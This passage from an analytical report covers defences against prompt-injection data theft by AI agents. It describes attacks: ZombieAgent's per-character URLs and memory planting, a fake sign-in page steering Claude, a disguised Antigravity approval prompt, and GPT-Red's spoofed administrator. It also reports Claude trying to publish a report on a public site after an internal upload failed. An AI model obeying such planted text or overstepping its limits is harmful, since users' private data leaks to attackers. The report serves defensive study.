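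### When the destination comes from a document

The expense claim is a difficult case for all these systems because the upload address comes from the wiki rather than the employee. A policy that accepts only addresses from the user blocks the upload, whether the guide is accurate or an intruder has altered it.

For tasks like this, in which the agent legitimately has to take the destination from a bill or an email, the policy in *Environment Steering* requires the address to come from a trusted source that the task points to. If the employee wrote "follow the expenses guide", the guide would qualify. An address from some other email would still fail, which rules out attacks like ShadowLeak's. But the rule would not stop an intruder who had edited the guide itself from getting the receipts.

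Prudentia's method has the same weakness. Before acting on an untrusted document, the agent can ask the user to endorse the document once instead of approving every action that follows. An employee who endorsed the expenses guide, probably without rereading it, would also endorse the intruder's paragraph. Kolluri and colleagues rejected a similar shortcut for releasing private data because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

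*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) ties consent to specific records and a specific destination. The employee would permit the agent to send these four receipts to this address, and the software would keep blocking everything else in the mailbox. If the guide were false, the intruder would get the receipts but not the doctor's letter.

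## Checking the exact web address

Nobody can list in advance every website that ChatGPT's users may ask it to read, so OpenAI checks whether the complete address of a requested page was already public, whoever owns the site. This check can stop an agent from writing private details into an address. But researchers have shown that an agent can also leak data by choosing among addresses that somebody else wrote.

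### How OpenAI's check works

OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that finds public web pages as a search engine does and records their addresses. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. When the agent is about to load a page or an image by itself, other software looks for the complete address in the crawler's record:

1. If the record contains exactly that address, the agent loads it without asking.
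2. If the record does not contain it, the software treats the address as unverified. It either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user, who can then decide whether to open it.

Addresses that the user types into the chat also seem to pass. This is Johann Rehberger's understanding of how ChatGPT behaves, as reported in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

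An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. In the tax-credit example, the address with the user's income and social security number did not exist until the agent filled in the blanks, so the crawler could not have recorded it, and the attacker could not have published it in advance without already knowing both numbers. The same reasoning applies to ShadowLeak. Encoding the details would not have helped the attacker, because the encoded address would also have been new.

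An attacker could try to publish every possible version of the address beforehand. Covering every nine-digit number would take a billion addresses, and the crawler would have to record them all. For a detail with few possible values, such as the user's home state, 50 addresses would be enough. OpenAI therefore says only that a public address is much less likely to contain private data.

Even a legitimate link can reveal a personal detail. In an example from OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*, a user asks where to buy a car nearby, and ChatGPT offers a link to a car-search page for London. Opening the link reveals to the site where the user lives. The London page has probably been public for years, so the agent could load it without a warning.

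### What a match leaves open

OpenAI limits its claim to quiet leaks through the address itself. A public page can still contain false or deceptive content, or harmful instructions for the agent. An attacker can also run such a page, and only has to publish it and wait for the crawler to find it.

The check is also of little use for the expense claim. When an agent uploads a hotel bill, it sends the file in the body of the request, and the address can be the same for every customer. If an intruder's upload page is on the public web, its address will match the record, and the intruder will receive the bill. The real validation firm may keep its upload page behind a login, where a crawler cannot see it, so the check could block the genuine service.

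The exact-address check also produces false alarms. Some websites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and OpenAI says ChatGPT then asks the user to confirm every link to those sites. ChatGPT probably also asks about pages published in the last few minutes and results that a site generates for one search, such as train times for a particular route and date. OpenAI rejected strict domain lists partly because of their false alarms, but its announcement gives no figures showing that the exact-address check produces fewer.

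A check also protects only the features that use it. Rehberger told OpenAI about leaks through web addresses in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the same flaw in Bing Chat that May by generally preventing the chat from loading images. OpenAI added its first address check in December 2023 but did not explain how the check decided which addresses were safe. According to Embrace The Red, Rehberger later found ways around it, and the macOS and iOS apps did not have it. Rehberger considers the 2026 version a significant improvement but worries that some OpenAI developers will build new features without knowing about the check.

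### ZombieAgent

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI barred ChatGPT from altering web addresses. ChatGPT could open an address exactly as written, but refused to add anything to it, even when told to. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how Zvika Babo, one of the researchers behind ShadowLeak, got data past this rule.

Babo's email listed complete web addresses, each standing for a letter, a digit or a space. The site's name again suggested an HR compliance service. When the user asked ChatGPT to do something in Gmail, it read the email, found the private information and spelled it out by opening the matching addresses in order. ChatGPT never altered an address, so it followed the new rule.

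Babo reported the flaw on 26 September 2025 and sent a version of the attack with a reported success rate of 100% three days later. Radware does not say how many times it ran the test. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, and Radware published its account on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

Radware does not say what the fix changed, but later that month OpenAI described its check against the crawler's record. The check is stricter than the ban on altering addresses, because an address that appears only in an attacker's email would fail it. However, an attacker can use pages that the crawler has already recorded. Rehberger points out that anyone with a fairly large website or blog probably has 36 such pages, one for each letter and digit. He had described this method in 2023, two years before ZombieAgent, and says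 OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges that it remains possible.

Spelling out data this way is slow, but an attacker may not have to finish in one conversation. In another version of ZombieAgent, a file that the user shared with ChatGPT planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, which keeps information from one chat to the next. ChatGPT then carried out the attacker's task before answering each new message. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking memory in any chat that had already used a connected service such as Gmail, but Radware found that ChatGPT could still use memory first and then the connected service.

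### Claude and the false sign-in page

Anthropic's rule for Claude depended on where an address came from, and did not require it to be public. When the company launched web_fetch, Claude's page-reading tool, in September 2025, Willison (2025) found its approach to safety particularly interesting. Claude could not construct its own addresses. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* in June 2026, Claude could open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, whether from the user, search results, pages Claude had already fetched, or tools that the developer ran.

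This rule is simpler to enforce than OpenAI's because it needs no record of the web, and it causes no false alarm when the user supplies the address of a page published an hour ago. But it lets an attacker supply addresses during the conversation. If Claude reads the attacker's page, it is then allowed to open every link on that page.

In July 2026, Ayush Paul's website deceived Claude with an invented sign-in procedure (Willison, 2026). The site presented itself as protected against abuse and asked AI assistants to authenticate by finding their user's profile. It claimed that the limits of Claude's own tool made it necessary to go through the profiles letter by letter. Claude could spell out the user's name, home city and employer because its ordinary chat product remembers facts about users from earlier conversations. The site showed the false instructions only to visitors that identified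 themselves as Claude, so a person checking the same page would not have seen them.

Anthropic paid Paul no reward, saying it had already found the problem itself. Its documentation had listed fetched pages among the permitted sources and warned of a remaining risk, though Willison calls the gap a loophole. Anthropic's later ban on following links from fetched pages makes ordinary browsing harder. An agent that opens a manual's table of contents can no longer go straight to a chapter, and has to find it through search or get the address from the user.

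The change still leaves some choices that an attacker could exploit, because search results remain a permitted source and can include the attacker's pages. Claude may therefore have much the same remaining weakness as ChatGPT, although the attacker would first have to get enough pages into the results.

### How much a choice reveals

ZombieAgent and the false sign-in page both exploited rules that examined each address separately. Information theory, which measures information in bits, gives an upper limit on how much a sequence of requests can leak. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the agent opens one of N permitted addresses and the attacker can see which, the attacker learns at most

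log₂ N bits

and k such requests reveal at most k × log₂ N bits. With 36 addresses, each request reveals up to 5.2 bits. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, which comes to 29.9 bits if all are equally likely. The table shows how many requests the agent would need to reveal it:

| Addresses to choose from | Most that one request reveals | Requests for a nine-digit number |
|---|---|---|
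| 2 | 1 bit | 30 |
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 9 |
| 36 | 5.2 bits | 6 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 3 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 29.9 bits | 1 |

OpenAI's check makes the attack in the last row impractical, because an attacker would have to get a billion addresses into the crawler's record. The attacks in the rows above it need far fewer addresses and only a few more requests. Rehberger suggests that an attacker could also use thousands of pages and teach the model what each one means, so a single request might stand for a whole word.

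Even one permitted address can reveal something, because the agent can either open it or not. An attacker could use a web page to instruct the agent to open a link only if the user's mailbox mentions a planned merger. The attacker would get only one bit of information, but it might be more valuable than a home address.

N includes only the addresses whose visitors the attacker can observe. An attacker learns nothing from an agent's choice among a million Wikipedia articles unless the attacker can see Wikipedia's logs. An agent that combined the exact-address check with a list of trusted domains could therefore leak much less than with either alone, though it could read far fewer sites.

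### Making the leak smaller

Rehberger proposes two measures in Embrace The Red. The software could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, so that a second request for the same address never reaches the site, or it could forbid the agent to visit an address more than once in a session. Either measure would garble words sent by the simplest method, which assigns one address to each letter. The site would receive only the first request for each address, so "Anna" would reach the attacker as "an".

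A more elaborate code could still leak a lot of data. Suppose the agent may open each of 36 addresses once, and the requests arrive so out of order that the attacker learns only which addresses it opened. There are 2³⁶ possible combinations, so the limit is 36 bits, which is more than enough to encode a nine-digit number. If the attacker also learns the order, the limit is about 138 bits. These are theoretical maximums, and a model might make mistakes with a complicated code. But an attacker who can add more pages doesn't need such a code. ZombieAgent used a separate address for each position in a block of text to keep the characters in order, which would also have avoided repeat visits within that block.

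Rehberger's measure, blocking repeat visits, would have done little against a site like Paul's if each step led to a new address. Anthropic already kept copies of fetched pages to improve performance, but a copy helps only when the agent returns to the same address. OpenAI's check is stronger here because its crawler would have to find the site's pages before the attack. If each address records all the letters chosen so far, a site that can receive any five-letter name needs more than 12 million pages. The two measures complement each other, since OpenAI's check makes it hard to use new addresses and Rehberger's would keep an attacker from easily reusing old ones.

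Developers can also limit the number of requests. Anthropic lets them set a maximum for web_fetch but sets none by default. Five requests, each to one of 36 addresses, reveal at most 26 bits, slightly fewer than an attacker needs to learn the nine-digit number. But an agent doing serious research may need to open dozens of pages, and an attacker with more addresses would learn more from each request.

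### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode removes this channel by keeping the agent's page requests from reaching outside websites. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that ChatGPT can then browse only copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored. A prompt injection may still cause the model to open pages, but however many addresses it requests, the requests stay inside OpenAI's network, where the attacker cannot see them.

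The mode also turns off Deep Research, Agent Mode and file downloads for data analysis, although users can still upload files. ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or retrieve them from the web, and users cannot give network access to code written in Canvas, its editing workspace. On personal accounts, the mode blocks live access to outside services and actions that change something in a connected app when these conflict with its protections. In organisation-managed workspaces, administrators decide which apps remain available.

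OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* advises those administrators to consider who could see the result of an action. Reading from a trusted app carries less risk than writing to it, because writing can put data where an attacker will find it. OpenAI recommends against allowing a write action, even in a trusted app, unless the administrator can confirm that outsiders won't see the result.

OpenAI introduced the mode for organisations on 13 February 2026. It designed the mode for executives and security teams at prominent companies, and said most users did not need it. On 4 June it began offering it to personal accounts. Willison (2026) approved of the mode because fixed software, not a model, enforces the limits. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. Data could be leaked through 36 ordinary pages, which supports his conclusion.

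Fixed limits can still have gaps. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that Check Point researchers had bypassed Lockdown Mode through ChatGPT's web code preview, and that OpenAI had patched the flaw. The mode also leaves memory unchanged and does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It cannot stop a false statement in an uploaded file from making an answer wrong.

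The main drawback of Lockdown Mode is that it limits what ChatGPT can do. Search results may be out of date or missing, and The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* argues that ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful. The article still considers the tradeoff worthwhile for anyone who handles sensitive data in ChatGPT. That is reasonable for someone who wants a summary of a confidential contract, which ChatGPT can still produce from an uploaded file. ChatGPT could also help the employee with the expense claim read the receipts, but it could not send them to the validation service, even if the service were genuine. OpenAI lets personal users turn the mode off for a single chat, but an employee who did so to file the claim would again rely on the ordinary checks.

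## Asking the user

Neither an allowlist nor a record of public web addresses can show whether the employer hired the validation firm. The employee may know, perhaps because they used the firm for last month's claim or remember the finance department's email announcing it. If they don't know, they can ask a colleague. Agents usually get this knowledge through an approval prompt, a question that stops the agent until the user permits or refuses an action.

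The employee can also give permission to send the receipts, which the wiki page cannot do because the receipts are the employee's to share. And if the agent has wrongly suspected a genuine service, the employee has to answer one question, but the claim doesn't fail.

But the user's answer is only as reliable as what they know about the service. An employee who checks the expenses guide to see whether the firm is genuine is relying on the same source as the agent, so a paragraph planted by an intruder would deceive both. The data also doesn't always belong to the user. In the ShadowLeak scenario, the home address was a new colleague's, and the user's consent would not have made it proper to send that address to a stranger.

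### How people answer

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands in approval prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

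An automated check that reviews commands in the user's place blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). People refused only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 (89.6%), barely more than the check alone.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure proves little by itself, because most commands are safe to approve. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they read plans more closely. This may be so, but users can also reject a safe plan because they want a different design. The agent also often learns of a claimed service only after the user has approved the plan, so the software would have to bring the plan back to the user whenever a new recipient appeared.

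Many users turn off permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and judged that faults in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). The paper attributes the skipped approvals to sessions with hundreds of prompts.

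### What the 13.6% can and cannot tell

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify a change to it. Willison accepted that people tire of confirming actions, but wanted more independent evidence for the company's safety claims. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline over a session, because people who reach their fiftieth prompt may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates from the study for the testers or the automated check, so part of the gap between them could reflect how readily each flags commands in general.

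Shell commands are also hard to read, and users might pay more attention to a request to share a payslip. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants were more comfortable with limited, low-risk access, and stricter about sensitive data and actions outside the task. However, what people tell an interviewer may differ from what they do when they are tired.

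People did much better in an experiment with plainer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Each prompt described the action in ordinary language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. The formula used for phishing gives a d′ of about 1.8, well above guessing.

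Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling, the action closest to a leak.

The gap between 59.6% and 13.6% can't be attributed to plain language alone, because the two studies differed in other ways. Yan's participants saw a short series in which more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many ordinary ones. The unrequested actions in Yan's study were also mostly mild, and some participants may have wanted the $12 insurance policy. Neither study measured how often an employee would approve an upload to a false validation service.

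Yan had another 35 participants set rules before the day began. For spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked under those rules about actions they hadn't requested, they approved 66.8%, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action case by case. The comparison is imperfect, because rule-setters never saw the actions they had banned and Yan recruited some of them later than the other groups. Still, designers should be wary of assuming that users who prefer to be asked will consider each request carefully.

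### What browser warnings add

Web browsers have been asking people similar questions for much longer. A browser that cannot verify a site's certificate shows a warning and lets the user leave or continue. In a laboratory study, *Crying Wolf* (Sunshine et al., 2009), 100 people looked up information on websites that triggered these warnings. At their bank's website, 90% continued past the warning in Firefox 2 and in Internet Explorer 7, but only 55% did so in Firefox 3, which had a redesigned warning.

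Laboratories make people look more careless than they are. When other researchers repeated the study, 46% of participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, who describe that replication, avoided the problem by collecting data on more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed to people during normal browsing. These are the shares of warnings that users clicked through:

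| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site known to spread malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Known phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate the browser could not verify | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Anthropic's 13.6% may therefore understate how careful developers are with their own code. But Akhawe and Felt found that people who used test versions of the browsers, and were probably more technical, clicked through certificate warnings more often than others, which hints that technical people may be less careful.

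The table also suggests that how people respond to a type of warning depends on how often it is right. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, while legitimate but badly configured websites triggered many of the certificate warnings. An agent's routine approval prompts are false alarms even more often than certificate warnings, because almost every action they cover is harmless.

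Design explains some but not all of the difference between the two browsers. Firefox remembered sites the user had accepted, so its users saw fewer repeat warnings, and Chrome blocked some important sites with faulty certificates entirely. Extra clicks seemed to matter little, since 84% of the people who took the first two steps past Firefox's certificate warning also took the third. Explanations behind a link mattered even less, as users opened Chrome's "Help me understand" text on 1.6% of certificate warnings. Nearly all users will therefore miss the recipient if an approval prompt puts it under "details".

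*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. The new version had shorter text, a bright blue button for the safe choice, and a grey link for the unsafe one that appeared only after a click on "Advanced". The share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%, but surveys showed that most people still did not understand the threat.

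That tradeoff makes sense when users lose little by leaving a website. It makes less sense for claimed services, because many are genuine and a prompt that steers everybody towards "no" would mostly stop legitimate work. A prompt about the receipts could instead highlight an option for getting more information, such as saving the expense claim while the employee asks the finance department.

Frequent prompts can also make rare ones less effective. According to *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2025), people who get used to ordinary notifications can become just as used to security warnings they have never seen before, even if they consciously know the difference. An earlier online experiment by Vance and colleagues found that the effect depends on how similar the notifications and warnings look. A question about sending private data should therefore have a different layout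 and button from frequent requests, such as those to run a test.

Chrome's developers have tried to limit how often users see a more recent warning, which appears before the browser opens a public site over an unencrypted connection. Chrome does not repeat it for sites the user visits regularly. In a trial described in *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three.

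### When the agent describes its own request

Even a rare and striking prompt to the user fails if its text is wrong. Odson and Morris (2026) demonstrated this on Google's Antigravity in *Faking the Pipeline*, a report for the AI bug bounty programme 0DIN. They sent the agent to a web page that contained a false report of a broken software build, hidden where a human visitor would not look, along with a supposed repair. The repair required the agent to display an image from an outside server, and the request for the image carried a secret key from the user's computer.

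Antigravity stopped to ask for approval to create a visual token for debugging, and the user agreed. The approval prompt didn't include the command that would read the key or the server that would receive it.

The agent had accepted the cover story and repeated it when summarizing the action, so it need not have been hiding anything. The user approved a description the attacker had in effect supplied. Odson and Morris conclude that an approval prompt protects the user only if it names the actual command and destination. Since the researchers ran both sides of the demonstration, it does not show how many real users would have said yes. But approving would hardly have been careless, because nothing in the question gave the user a reason to refuse. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly criticizes products that ask for permission without giving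 any context, which leaves users essentially guessing.

OpenAI's warning for unverified links is better because it shows the user the information that would leave the conversation. It displays the URL and explains that opening it may share data from the conversation. The information itself has to be visible because an attacker can encode it in the URL. In ShadowLeak, a user who saw only the finished URL would find a meaningless string instead of the colleague's name and home address.

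The link warning still doesn't show where ChatGPT got the address. On its help page, OpenAI tells users to review the website and make sure they trust it, but they may not be able to judge whether it is trustworthy.

### Two questions about the same receipts

Suppose the expense agent has read the guide and is ready to upload the files. A poor question would be:

> Your receipts need to be validated before the claim can continue. Proceed?

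This presents the guide's claim as a fact. The employee cannot tell that the files will leave the company, and "no" appears to mean giving up the reimbursement. A better question for the same upload, with an invented firm, might be:

> Do you want to send four files to an outside company at clearslip.example? The files are two train tickets, a restaurant receipt and a hotel bill that includes your home address. The expenses guide on the company wiki says this service must validate receipts, but you did not mention it. The finance department's supplier list does not include this company, and the domain is six weeks old. If you are not sure, the claim can stay as a draft while you ask the finance department. You can choose "Save draft" or "Send these four files once".

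The recipient and the files come first because many people will read no further. Ordinary software should fill in both from the pending request, so that a deceived model cannot rename the recipient or leave out a file. The line about the source shows the employee that the guide is the only evidence. Listing the checks saves the employee from repeating them and lets them ask finance about a missing entry on the supplier list.

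The draft option matters as much as the warning, because an employee who can only choose between sending the files and losing the money has a strong reason to send them. OpenAI's link warning also comes with an alternative, since the company advises users who are suspicious to ask ChatGPT for another source or a summary.

The better question is also longer. Felt and colleagues found that advice on warnings conflicts, because people understand specific risks better but often read none of a long text. They chose brevity. If an agent asked the longer question about every file, its user would soon stop reading it. Good wording helps a person refuse only if they are paying attention. Yan's participants saw the data, recipient or amount and still approved about 40% of the unrequested actions.

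### When asking fails

Some agents work when nobody is available to answer questions. According to Anthropic, the robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight and looks at their work in the morning. A prompt at 2 a.m. either halts the job for hours or, if the software treats no reply as approval, fails to protect the user. For the expense claim, the agent could fill in the form, hold the upload and leave the question for the user to answer in the morning. That works only if the rest of the job doesn't depend on the answer.

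An agent that encounters new services all day has a different problem, because each question it asks makes the next one less effective. The software can ask less often by remembering the user's answers, but it is safer to remember each approval only for a specific use. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* points out that "always allow" quietly widens what the agent may do, and Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. If the employee approves the validation firm, the software could remember that travel receipts may go there for expense claims, and ask again before it sends the firm anything else.

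Asking the user helps least when the user knows no more than the agent. Few employees can tell from a domain name whether it belongs to their employer's contractor. The agent can instead ask something they may know, such as whether finance has ever mentioned the firm. If they don't know, the question should go to the finance department. If finance confirms the firm, it could be added to the allowlist for every employee, so the agent would not have to ask the next one.

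## Training models to doubt unverified claims

The agent will ask the employee or the finance department about the validation firm only if something makes it stop first. Software outside the model can force a stop at every new address, but it doesn't take into account the employee's request or the expenses guide, which are both in the model's context. AI companies therefore train models to recognize doubtful requests, and some add a second model that reviews the first model's planned actions.

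In the expense claim, a well-trained agent would treat the guide's sentence as information that a validation service may exist, not as permission to use it. It would notice that filing a claim now meant sending four files to an outside company. It would check a source other than the guide, such as the finance department's supplier list, and tell the employee where it had sent the files or why it had held them back.

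### What the companies ask of their models

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, told models to treat instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information rather than commands, as quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The February 2025 version ranked untrusted text last in authority and told models to ignore its instructions by default, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

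The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance is now organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the order of authority essentially unchanged. The Spec now names manipulation by third parties as a main source of risk. It also tells models not to get around a restriction by indirect means, as Gemini did in Antigravity when it printed a file it could not open normally. Models should also treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, so a false claim that an upload is a trial run should make no difference.

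Users can now explicitly override the section on controlling side effects, which used to bind both them and developers. Mowshowitz regrets this slight loosening of the rules but reports Claude Opus's view that it changes little in practice. It probably matters even less for claimed services, because a wiki page or an email still has no authority to override anything. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that, under this section, models should prefer reversible actions, keep them in proportion to the task and avoid bad surprises. Uploading a receipt to a stranger does badly on all three, since the disclosure can't be undone.

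Anthropic's constitution treats instructions in documents the same way. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's reliance on rules. That difference may matter for claimed services, since OpenAI's ranking covers commands but not factual statements. OpenAI's tax-credit example goes beyond the ranking because the agent looks for official guidance first.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well models follow these documents. OpenAI has published tests based on the Spec, but they cover only text conversations. The company said it measured behaviour in agentic settings internally and planned to extend the public tests.

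### Ranking instructions by source

In 2024 OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy, a way to train models to respect an order of authority. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explains that each input is labeled with a privilege level, such as system, developer, user or tool. Training teaches the model to follow the higher-level instruction when two conflict.

IH-Challenge, a training set from 2026, turns such conflicts into exercises that a computer can grade. In one exercise, a high-ranking message gives the model a secret PIN and forbids it to reveal any of the digits. A lower-ranking message contains a blank, which an attacking model fills with text meant to extract the PIN. A short program then checks the answer for the digits, so no person or second model has to judge whether the attack worked, which makes the exercise easy to repeat.

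A program can also mark responses incorrectly. When the rules banned emojis and symbols, one attacking model asked for an answer in Chinese, which the program counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attacking models commonly used such ambiguous cases. A model trained on them might wrongly become more reluctant to grant ordinary requests.

The ranking also has nothing to resolve in the expense claim, where the guide's sentence contradicts no higher instruction.

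Another weakness is that the model has to identify where a text came from. GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained, learned to write search results that imitate the target model's own reasoning. In one example, the imitation cites a policy that doesn't exist, and the target treats this as its own reasoning and sends out simulated user data. In a chat test, GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had trained on the instruction hierarchy but not against a strong automated attacker, resisted only 5.2% of these attacks. GPT-5.6, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%.

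GPT-Red also attacked a working vending-machine business in OpenAI's office, run by an agent that the company Andon Labs had built. It sent the agent a message with made-up data that made the sender look like a trusted administrator, and the agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. An agent can correctly rank whose instructions to follow and still obey a stranger if it believes the stranger's false claim of identity. Software that checked the sender's account would have prevented this mistake without training.

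### Attackers whose successes become training data

A model trained on a fixed collection of attacks can learn to recognise those attacks and little else. OpenAI therefore keeps producing new ones with automated attackers, such as the one it built for its browser agent. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), this attacker is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, so it learns to favour methods that work. OpenAI hopes the attacker will find attacks before criminals do because it has access to the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders cannot see.

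In one successful attack, the attacker used an email to make the agent resign on behalf of a user who had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained new versions of the agent on the attacks that still worked, and by 22 December 2025 it had released one of these versions to all Atlas users. OpenAI also used records of the successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

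GPT-Red followed in July 2026 on a much larger scale, with attacker and defenders learning together. A round of training goes roughly like this:

1. The training software picks an ordinary task, such as web research or a coding job, and a model to defend it.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as an email or a web page, and a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
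3. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender, revises them and submits one.
4. Automatic checks reject the draft if it changes anything a real attacker could not reach.
5. The defender does the task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and for completing the user's task.
6. Both models update.

The reward for completing the task keeps the defender from refusing everything. But it teaches the defender to tell genuine services from false ones only if enough tasks depend on a genuine service that the user never mentioned.

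The paper's examples include invented requirements similar to the one in the expenses guide. In one, according to a document, diagnostic files have to go to a support address. GPT-5.1 sent a folder there, but GPT-5.6 dismissed the text as a strange instruction someone had inserted. In another, a software check fails, supposedly because of a missing setup step that would download a helper script. GPT-5.5 added and ran the step, while GPT-5.6 ran the project's checks without it.

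These are real improvements on the kind of story that deceived agents in 2025. But GPT-5.6 could finish both tasks without the invented service, and in the short reasoning shown for the first example, it never considers whether the support address was genuine. It may have recognised the style of an attack, or noticed that the task didn't need the upload. Neither would help much with the expense claim, where the guide is plainly written and the form rejects any receipt without a reference number. More generally, OpenAI acknowledges in its account of the Model Spec that models can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

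The training also relies on attackers being unable to change privileged files, such as a user's file of standing instructions for a coding agent. An expenses guide has a similar role once the employee tells the agent to follow it, but many more people can probably edit it.

### A second model that checks each action

Training can fail in any given case, so Claude Code's auto mode adds a classifier, a separate model that reviews each action before Claude takes it. The classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Another component scans web pages, files and tool outputs for hidden instructions. If it finds any, it adds a warning before Claude reads the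 content.

According to Anthropic, the classifier now also checks whether the destination of some data is public, private or trusted before the transfer. Programmers often send code to shared repositories, and the same command can be routine or a leak, depending on who can read the repository.

An incident at Anthropic shows why this matters even without an attacker. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Claude had treated the new recipient as a mere technical detail, though not because it believed a false claim about the site. An agent might also treat a validation service as a technical detail.

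In auto mode, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants such a transfer has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. If a checker for the expense agent treated receipts as secrets, it would block uploads to an intruder, but it would also block uploads to the real validation firm unless someone had told it that the firm was trusted. The check therefore still depends on the kind of information that goes into an allowlist.

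Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the classifier for two weeks. Apollo inserted artificial attacks, including attempts to exfiltrate data, into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository was public, and Apollo tested it again. The classifier missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%.

That total includes attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic before the changes, but the improvement seems to extend to new attacks. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on that set had also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 7.8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%).

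Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and people who approve actions by hand may do riskier work.

### How often attacks still succeed

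Trajectory Labs ran the July 2026 test in which Claude resisted all 720 attempts. Anthropic had commissioned the test to compare its models with OpenAI's. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which an injection was meant to cause serious harm, such as a sensitive data leak, financial fraud or password theft. It withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and ran each one ten times, for 720 attempts per configuration.

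| Model | Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, on average | None beyond the model's training | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review, OpenAI's similar checker | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | None beyond the model's training | 19.03% |

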